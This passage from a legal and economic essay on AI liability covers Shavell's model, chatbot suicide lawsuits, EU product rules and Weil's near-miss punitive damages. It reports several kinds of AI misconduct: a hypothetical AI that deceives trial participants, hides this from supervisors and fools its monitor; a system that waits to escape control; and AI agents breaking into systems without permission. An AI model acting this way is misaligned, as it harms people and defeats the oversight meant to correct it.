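At that level, one more dollar spent on care would prevent one dollar of expected harm. Spending less would mean skipping precautions that prevent more harm than they cost, and spending more would cost more than it saved.

A company that faces only liability minimizes a different sum:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that victims sue successfully after an accident, and *y* is the value of the company's assets. The term *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a successful lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two sums are identical, so a selfish company chooses the level of care that is best for society. Otherwise it takes too little care. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, a larger harm gives the company no further reason to be careful.

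A regulator can order companies to take care even if they couldn't pay for the harm they caused or nobody would sue them. But Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell how much harm each company might do. It knows only the range across all companies, so it sets a single standard that suits the average one. Companies that pose little danger then have to spend too much on care, and the most dangerous are allowed to spend too little.

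The best choice depends on how badly these problems weaken liability:

- Liability alone is best when a lawsuit is certain and every company could pay for the worst harm it might cause.
- Regulation alone is best when lawsuits are so unlikely, or assets so small, that no company would do more than the standard requires.
- In between, it is best to use both.

When companies face both regulation and liability, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone, because fear of lawsuits will push the more dangerous companies beyond it. Shavell illustrates this with injurers who might each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best standard would require each to spend $86.12 on care. If each has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued after an accident, the best standard is only $70, and most will voluntarily spend more. With $60,000 in assets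 and a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, liability adds nothing, and the best standard is again $86.12.

Combining a minimum standard with lawsuits works only if victims can still sue a company that has met the standard, which American law generally allows. If an AI statute made compliance a complete defense, developers would have less reason to do more than the minimum, so the minimum would have to be stricter.

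Shavell also considers cases where the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't. If companies underestimate the danger, the threat of a lawsuit won't make them careful enough, however rich they are, but a rule can. If they overestimate it, they may already be taking more than enough care, and a rule may be unnecessary.

### Three precautions against a $200 billion disaster

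Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety program. Ramakrishnan uses the example to compare kinds of liability, but his figures can also be used in Shavell's formulas. The table assumes that the developer is strictly liable and certain to be sued.

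| Safety program | Cost of program | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is clearly the best for society. It costs $190 million more than the basic one and reduces the expected harm by $1.8 billion. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so the same reduction in risk is worth only $45 million to it, and it chooses the basic program.

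The advanced program becomes worthwhile for a developer with more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive one for a developer with more than $37.5 billion. If victims have only an even chance of suing successfully, both thresholds double, to $16 billion and $75 billion. A rule requiring the comprehensive program would work at any level of wealth, provided the regulator knew which program to require and could check that the developer was following it.

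### The judgment-proof problem

Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof company may take up an activity it should avoid altogether. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility may build the plant anyway because it would bear only a small part of them.

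Such companies also have less reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Buying less coverage, or none, can therefore be rational.

A negligence rule reduces the problem because it rewards care more than strict liability does. In Ramakrishnan's example, if a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the $5 billion developer could spend $50 million on it and be free of liability. That is cheaper than the basic program, which costs $60 million including expected damages. If the court required the comprehensive program, however, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would still choose the basic program. Only a developer with more than $30 billion would find it cheaper to comply.

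Real trials are less predictable than this. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely what courts consider reasonable care matches what actually reduces risk. He adds that negligence strengthens the position of a company's lawyers because, unlike under strict liability, they can tell its executives that good testing might save the company from bankruptcy. But he concludes that negligence isn't enough and that developers also need binding rules in advance.

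The incentives can get worse after a first disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that a developer in financial trouble would race faster to build more powerful AI.

### How much could a leading developer pay?

The largest developers now have far more than $5 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That makes about $212 billion, before fees and any spending since the filing.

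Anthropic could therefore just about pay for the $200 billion disaster in the example. A company that rich would choose the comprehensive program even under strict liability, unless the chance of a successful lawsuit fell below about 19 percent. For harms up to this size, the judgment-proof problem applies mainly to smaller developers, including startups that publish their models' weights.

Harm of more than about $200 billion would exceed the money Anthropic has on hand. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), but victims couldn't count on collecting anything like that. That value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which might collapse after a disaster.

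Victims might also have to share the money with other creditors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports how much Anthropic has promised to spend on purchases and leases. If its suppliers claimed all of it in bankruptcy and ranked equally with the victims of a $200 billion disaster, the victims would receive only about $39 billion of the $212 billion. The suppliers' real claims would probably be much smaller, because they could sell the unused computing power to someone else.

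An older and more diversified company might be able to pay more. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $200 billion is about two years of profit at that rate. But it doesn't have much cash to spare. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Its ability to pay would depend partly on whether investors and lenders still trusted it after the disaster.

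No developer could pay for the damage in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of disaster, but a disaster would do $1 trillion in damage with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. The expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

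### What the model leaves out

In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is but knows the average harm and how well precautions work. With frontier AI, officials often know neither. They might require an expensive test that misses the real danger, or set a standard that developers have already passed. Judges and juries are no better informed, and Ramakrishnan warns that victims may struggle to find independent experts to testify. Many people at the outside organizations that test frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. These organizations also need the developers' permission to do their work. Officials' ignorance is therefore a weak reason to rely on courts and a better reason to start with rules that make companies investigate risks and share what they find, especially since liability can discourage both.

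A regulator may also serve the companies it is supposed to control, which economists call *capture*. Companies have more money and more at stake in a technical rule than the public does, and officials may hope to work for them later. Shavell's formal model leaves capture out, although he acknowledges that interest groups influence real choices between liability and regulation. A jury that sits for one case is harder to capture. This is one reason to keep liability even where rules exist, since victims can still sue if the regulator has been too lenient.

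Some harms have no remedy in court. Ramakrishnan describes an AI model that repeatedly enters a company's database without permission. It deletes nothing, but the company spends a lot investigating the intrusion and protecting itself. Tort law generally offers no compensation for this, although a human who did the same might be violating a federal computer crime statute. In Shavell's terms, the chance of a successful lawsuit is zero, however wealthy the developer is. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill such gaps by basing new duties of care on existing criminal law. That might help a company with a large bill, but it would do less for voters whose trust in elections has declined, because no single voter has a loss that a court could easily measure.

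The model also puts a dollar value on every harm and adds up the expected costs. That is reasonable for a damaged garage, which money can repair, but compensation can't restore a life, and it is useless if the disaster destroys the courts or most of the people who might have sued. Shavell's formula can represent such a loss only as an extremely large *h*, and choosing its size is as much a moral judgment as an economic one. For irreversible harm, liability can only work as a deterrent, and it deters least when the harm far exceeds what the company could pay.

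### Choosing between an old regulator and a new one

Shavell's test can show that a risk needs rules in advance, but not who should write and enforce them. Four more questions help decide whether that should be an existing agency or a new one.

1. Does an existing body have a legal mandate? A medical board can act against unlicensed practice, but not against a dangerous experiment inside an AI company. If no agency has authority over a risk, the legislature has to grant it, though it can give that authority to an old agency.
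2. Can it see inside the company? The American road safety regulator can investigate carmakers, and the Environmental Protection Agency can require companies to test chemicals and report the results. An AI regulator would need similar access to test results, safety records and the models themselves, including models that are not for sale.
3. Does it have the expertise to understand what it sees? Few existing agencies do. A new agency would have the same difficulty, since it would recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked for developers.
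4. Can it act quickly enough? A regulator that needs years to write a rule can't keep up with models that change every few months. It may need the power to update technical standards quickly and to order a temporary halt in an emergency. Creating a new agency also takes time, because it has to hire staff and establish its procedures before it can do much.

An agency that has the mandate but lacks access, staff or speed needs more powers or a bigger budget, which is the second step on the four-step scale. If companies have no clear duty to follow, the legislature has to write a new rule, but an existing agency can still enforce it. A new institution makes sense when every existing one would need so many changes that its experience would hardly help, or when the new work would conflict with the work it already does. The Atomic Energy Commission had such a conflict because it was supposed to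 both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to a separate body.

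## How well does product liability deal with harm from AI products?

Shavell's test favors lawsuits for most people injured by a chatbot, since they know which one they used and the leading developers can pay. Two such lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on Character.AI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

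Neither case has reached a jury. A federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and four others, as Ramakrishnan notes. The Raines' suit is still pending. In February 2026 a California court grouped it with eleven others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by December 1. Plaintiffs' lawyers expect at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

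### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. Someone harmed by a service, such as an accountant's bad advice, normally has to prove negligence. According to Focal News, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families suing the company argue that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects.

In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction comes from cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because product liability covers the physical book and not the information in it. A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design, but a chatbot's sentences are harder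 to classify because designing a language model largely means shaping what it tends to say.

Conway's ruling does not bind the California judge, and other courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product and a California judge who decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products. That judge still let negligence claims against the platforms continue. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports verdicts against social media companies for harm to minors in California and New Mexico state courts in March 2026. The families suing OpenAI could therefore win on negligence even if the court decides that the company's software is not a product. The Raines, like Winters, plead both strict liability and negligence in their *First Amended Complaint*.

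### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. The case settled before she had to decide the question, so other developers can raise the defense again. It is stronger against a lawsuit over gloomy philosophical remarks, which comes close to punishing ideas, than against one over missing parental controls.

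OpenAI has also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to a news report, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. This 1996 federal law generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. If a Facebook user posts dangerous medical advice, an injured reader usually can't sue Facebook as its publisher. The law fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model composes the answers. A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to a user's prompt, but that would require a very broad reading of what counts as someone else's content. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots.

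### Why the defect is usually in the design

A soda bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect, and if it injures someone, the maker has to pay however good its quality control was. If every bottle in the line is too thin, the defect is in the design, and the injured person usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the bottle safer.

AI models rarely have manufacturing defects like a crack in a single bottle. A developer runs copies of the same model for everyone, and a harmful answer usually results from how the model was trained, not from a fault in one copy. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that courts therefore tend to treat harmful outputs as design defects. Manufacturing defects in AI products are mostly limited to physical faults, such as a bad sensor in a self-driving car.

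Plaintiffs lose much of the benefit of strict liability when they challenge a product's design, because under the usual *risk-utility test* a court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and asks whether a safer alternative was practical. The Raines might argue that ChatGPT should end conversations about suicide or alert a parent. OpenAI might reply that ending a conversation abandons someone in distress, and that alerts would stop teenagers from asking for help. To rebut that, the family needs experts who can predict how a different design would have affected millions of other conversations, and OpenAI has most of the data.

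California's product liability law favors plaintiffs more than most states' laws do. Under a 1978 decision of its supreme court, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Plaintiffs can sometimes instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Plaintiffs don't get these advantages in ordinary negligence claims, so OpenAI has a practical reason to insist that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

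Developers also have a duty to warn users of dangers. A failure-to-warn claim doesn't require proof that a safer design was possible, but Herbosch doubts that warnings can fully convey the risks of a complex system. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes gives users little idea that the chatbot might reinforce a delusion over several months.

### Did the chatbot cause the injury?

OpenAI's main answer to the Raines is that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company pointed to its terms of use, which forbid minors from using the service without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Bloomberg's Metz that Adam had used ChatGPT in exactly the way OpenAI programmed it to act. The misuse argument looks weak as a complete defense, since producers generally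 have to guard against foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager will ignore the terms of use.

OpenAI's claim that Adam was already mentally ill is a stronger argument. A plaintiff must show that the company's particular failing caused the harm, not just that the chatbot was involved. If the failing was too little testing, the family must show that more testing would have led to a safer answer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that AI's opacity makes this so hard to prove that developers should be strictly liable.

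Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed rules of proof that would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a manufacturer leaves out a warning, for example, courts often presume that the user would have followed it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain refused to search for a missing crewman last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court awarded full damages. Courts are often more lenient about causation when a plaintiff has strong evidence of carelessness. A developer's internal safety records are therefore especially valuable in court, even if they can't show exactly why a model gave a particular answer.

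### Suppliers, bystanders and other people's crimes

Product liability can reach several companies in a supply chain. Conway let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI. A suit against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over the killing of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, also raises the question of whether liability extends beyond the chatbot's developer. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause a parallel suit over the two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

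Adams was not the user, but product liability has long protected bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. The greater difficulty is that someone else committed the violence. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone.

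The law usually doesn't require people to protect strangers from a third person's crimes. Ramakrishnan cites an exception from 2008, when Florida's supreme court ruled that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The comparison is difficult for the plaintiff because anthrax is obviously dangerous and its holder can lock it away. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, and most violent-sounding conversations presumably come from novelists, worried relatives and people who are merely angry. OpenAI's argument will be much stronger if the gunman's chats were ambiguous than if they amounted to a plan.

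OpenAI cannot plead ignorance as easily after someone has warned it. In another California case, a woman says she reported that ChatGPT was feeding her stalker's delusions. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In April 2026 a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order shows that a court can sometimes act before an injury if the person in danger knows about the threat.

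### When a state sues

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. The complaints describe the chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of making its models flattering and humanlike to make users dependent on them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Florida sued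 earlier, so courts in nine states will now consider similar claims.

A state that sues over deceptive marketing avoids some of the difficulties that the families face. It can focus on what the company promised and knew, and it generally doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that it is a product. But penalties usually go to the state, not the victims, and the claim depends on false promises. A developer that openly described its chatbot as unsafe for teenagers would be harder to sue this way, even if it did little to stop them from using it.

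### Three proposals for repair

Herbosch wants courts to keep ordinary liability law but make three adjustments. One is to treat flawed or biased training data that makes a system perform badly like a manufacturing defect, so the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. This would restore some of the pressure that strict liability is supposed to put on developers. It would also lead to disputes over which data is flawed, because every large collection of text contains errors and a harmful answer seldom comes from one identifiable document.

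He would also borrow the *loss of chance* rule from medical malpractice. Suppose a developer's negligence deprived a patient of a 30 percent chance of avoiding a $1 million injury. The patient would get nothing under the ordinary rule, because the negligence probably made no difference, but would get $300,000 under loss of chance. If courts applied the formula to everyone, though, a patient who lost a 70 percent chance would get $700,000 instead of the full $1 million.

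Herbosch's last adjustment concerns users. He argues that a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate but follows the tool blindly should bear responsibility, because otherwise developers might withhold tools that help careful users. He would expect less of users who can't understand the risks. By that reasoning, a hospital could share the blame for a wrong diagnosis, but a 15-year-old should not be blamed for trusting a chatbot.

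Ramakrishnan would change what an injured person must prove to reach a jury. A judge can end a negligence case early if the plaintiff has no evidence that the defendant was careless. But if a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, courts let the jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Ramakrishnan proposes allowing the same inference when an AI model plainly malfunctions. A malfunction could mean behavior that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful, but a bolder version of the proposal would require the developer to prove it.

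He thinks victims of shocking failures could probably find evidence of carelessness and win without his proposal, but searching for that evidence is expensive and lowers the amount they can get in a settlement. Because his proposal belongs to negligence law, it would also apply where product liability doesn't, such as when a developer gives a model away for noncommercial reasons or causes harm with a model it never sold.

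This proposal would make the clearest cases cheaper to litigate but leave the rest to experts. The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, involves both kinds of claim. His father's complaint alleges that ChatGPT complied when Mathias asked to schedule social media posts for after his death, Focal News reports. Almost anyone would call that a malfunction. The complaint also blames months of dark conversations about Stoic philosophy, which are much harder to judge one message at a time. The proposal would likewise do little for Scott Winters if a jury found the advice to rest in his recliner wrong but not absurd.

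A third proposal is to choose the liability rule according to how the AI is used and the type of harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the case. They think it would often be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, treat all AI as a service, or give all AI Section 230-style immunity. They also argue that opacity is not the main obstacle to deciding liability, because a court can ask whether a company acted reasonably or a design was safe enough without reconstructing how a model reached its answer.

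Choosing the liability rule by a product's purpose makes sense for single-purpose products. The maker of a self-driving car can find out in advance which rule applies. A chatbot's purpose can change during a conversation, as it did when Winters moved from geography to X-rays. Courts could apply the rule that fits what the chatbot was doing when it caused the injury, but the developer would then have to design one model to meet several legal standards.

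### The case against a special law for AI

*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes extra liability for using AI. Lyons argues that an applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a prejudiced manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. He says extra liability discourages companies from adopting AI, even where it would be fairer than the people it replaces, and that the cost of audits and lawyers favors large companies over startups and nonprofits. He prefers Utah's approach, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and prevents them from blaming it when they break consumer law. If AI reveals a gap in the law, he would fix the law for everyone.

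His examples, a Colorado statute and a New York City rule on hiring software, concern biased decisions, not physical injuries. Someone who loses a job because of a biased manager has roughly the same kind of evidence as someone who loses it because of biased software, but the Raines have to prove how a safer version of ChatGPT would have behaved. Still, his principle is a useful check on the proposed fixes. The malfunction rule easily satisfies it, since courts already apply something similar to exploding bottles, and so does loss of chance. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, violates it by creating a new federal claim specifically against AI developers.

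### Europe's new rules

The European Union updated its general product liability law in 2024, replacing rules that dated from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the new directive, 2024/2853, into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Governments often miss such deadlines, and people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law. In a country that is late, an injured person may have to rely on the old law until then.

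The new directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail in Europe. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It also exempts information as such. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. An injured reader lost because the advice was not a product. Developers may say the same about a chatbot's advice. Users should be able to answer that their complaint is about the software that produced the advice, but courts have yet to decide.

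Injured people still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they get more help than most Americans:

- A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
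- The court must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The rule on obvious malfunctions closely resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal but goes further by making the company disprove the defect. The directive also keeps manufacturers responsible for software updates under their control, which matters for models that change after people start using them.

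In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could weaken product liability for AI, because even developers don't fully understand their models and so may use it often. Courts could limit it by asking whether anyone could have discovered the harmful behavior, rather than whether anyone could have explained it.

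The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used exclusively for work, and loss of data, unless the data was used for work at all. It excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. A family that loses its savings because of a chatbot's tax advice, or a company whose systems an AI agent broke into, would have to rely on other national laws.

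### The directive that Europe dropped

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims for some of those losses under national negligence laws. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

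The withdrawal became controversial again after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialists and Greens called for new liability legislation when the European Parliament debated AI rules on October 22. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the act is enough. But Axel Voss, a German conservative, is among the members who see a gap, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines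 exactly.

Virkkunen and Kokalari have a point about prevention, but the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages. The phone charger is also a poor example of the gap, because the new product directive already covers a chatbot that injures its user. The case for another law is stronger for businesses, purely financial losses and accidents during testing, when there may be no product on the market. A revived directive would add little for someone like Winters.

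### Where ordinary injuries fall on the scale

Existing law is enough for most physical injuries to users. Victims can identify the developer, lawyers are willing to take their cases, and victims can still sue for negligence if a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. The lawsuits have already had some effect. Metz reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers who may be in distress. The Habib complaint alleges that ChatGPT was still failing a teenager months later, so the threat of damages has not solved the problem, though courts have barely begun to award any.

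This conclusion would change if American judges refused to relax the rules of proof. Legislatures should then adopt Europe's provisions on disclosure and obvious malfunctions. These would be new rules, but existing courts could enforce them. Purely financial or emotional losses already require new rules or a broader reading of negligence, because American courts seldom compensate them when nobody was physically hurt.

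Two recurring dangers, harm to children in suicidal crises and violence against bystanders, also justify new rules now. The harm to children is similar and frequent enough that one clear requirement would probably cost less than dozens of trials. Nobody has yet defined when signs that a user is planning violence oblige a developer to lock the account or warn someone. A legislature should set a high threshold, such as a specific threat or a credible report from the person in danger, because a low one would expose many innocent users to the police. Courts and attorneys general could enforce both requirements without a new institution.

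## Can liability and insurance deter disasters too large to pay for?

The threat of ordinary lawsuits does too little to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the developer owns. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability for developers, argues that courts could get around this judgment-proof problem by charging developers for the danger before a disaster happens.

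### A price for near misses

A developer keeps much of the profit from a powerful model, while strangers bear most of the risk that it will help someone build a biological weapon. Economists usually want whoever imposes a risk or harm on others to pay for it. Governments can make polluters pay for climate damage by taxing carbon, because each ton emitted does about the same damage. Nobody can measure the danger of a new AI model that easily, so Weil would have courts decide what the developer owes after harm has occurred.

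His tool is *punitive damages*, which courts can add to the compensation for a victim's losses. Courts would add them after a *near miss*, in which an AI system does harm that the company can pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and fools a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. The company never wanted the system to behave this way and had no good reason to expect the failure to stay so small. A system with bigger goals or more patience might have behaved well until it could cause much more harm.

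Suppose that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary compensation. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

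The $2 billion award covers the full risk only if every company that takes this gamble has a near miss and loses in court. If each gamble has a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, 500 gambles lead to one catastrophe on average, and 500 awards of $2 billion add up to $1 trillion. If most gambles cause no visible trouble, each award must be larger. The table compares the awards with the $5 billion developer from Ramakrishnan's example and with Anthropic's roughly $212 billion.

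| Near misses punished per $1 trillion catastrophe | Award needed each time | Could a $5 billion developer pay? | Could Anthropic pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 500 (Weil's example) | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | $20 billion | No | Yes |
| 10 | $100 billion | No | Yes, but only twice |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine, Weil accepts that his scheme depends on the number of warning shots per catastrophe. With 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most a company could pay or insure. He doubts that they would deter the most extreme risks if there were only ten.

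### Obstacles in American law

Courts normally award punitive damages only against a defendant who acted with malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that few plaintiffs could prove either in an AI case. He argues that the requirement makes little sense if the damages are meant to deter, and that state courts could drop it on their own authority.

The constitutional limits on punitive damages are harder to overcome. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be fair to the defendant, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the trial participants would share $90 million instead of $2 billion. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside it. In one helpful precedent,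 from 1993, the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more if it had succeeded. But that was potential harm to the plaintiff rather than to the whole world.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil calls this a formidable problem and wants safety researchers to develop better ways to estimate that chance.

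### Disasters that give no warning

Weil concedes that his scheme fails if dangerous systems rarely cause small accidents first. This could easily be true of loss of control, because a system that understood its situation well enough to wait for a better opportunity would give no one grounds to sue until it was too late. He also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer might train its model not to deceive trial participants without changing whatever made it willing to deceive.

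Other harms, such as election interference, never reach a court. No one could hold Meta liable, either, if it published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI rushed its next model in response, and that model hurt someone. Weil thinks the danger of speeding up the race in this way may justify regulating the publication of model weights directly.

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that a strict regime in one country could push developers to move abroad. They would still be liable for injuries in the country they had left, but victims would struggle to collect from a company with no assets there. Treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments would help, though Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Governments are even harder to deter, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and officials care more about politics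 than about damages.

### When a company has nothing left to lose

Ramakrishnan makes a different objection, that the threat of ruin distorts a company's choices. In his example, a developer chooses between a release with a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion disaster and a more profitable release with the same risk of a $5 trillion disaster. If the developer is worth $900 billion, strict liability gives both releases the same expected cost of $9 billion, which is 1 percent of $900 billion.

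Under a negligence rule, the safer choice may protect the company from liability. Suppose that choice gives the developer a one-in-four chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, while the riskier choice gives it none. The developer's expected cost from the safer release falls to $6.75 billion, so it would give up as much as $2.25 billion in profit to choose that release. This incentive is real but small compared with the $40 billion reduction in expected harm to society.

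Weil's punitive damages would work much better if a near miss were sure to follow either release. The award would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, a gap that exactly matches the difference in harm. The two men therefore disagree less about incentives than about whether near misses will happen and whether juries can put a dollar value on them.

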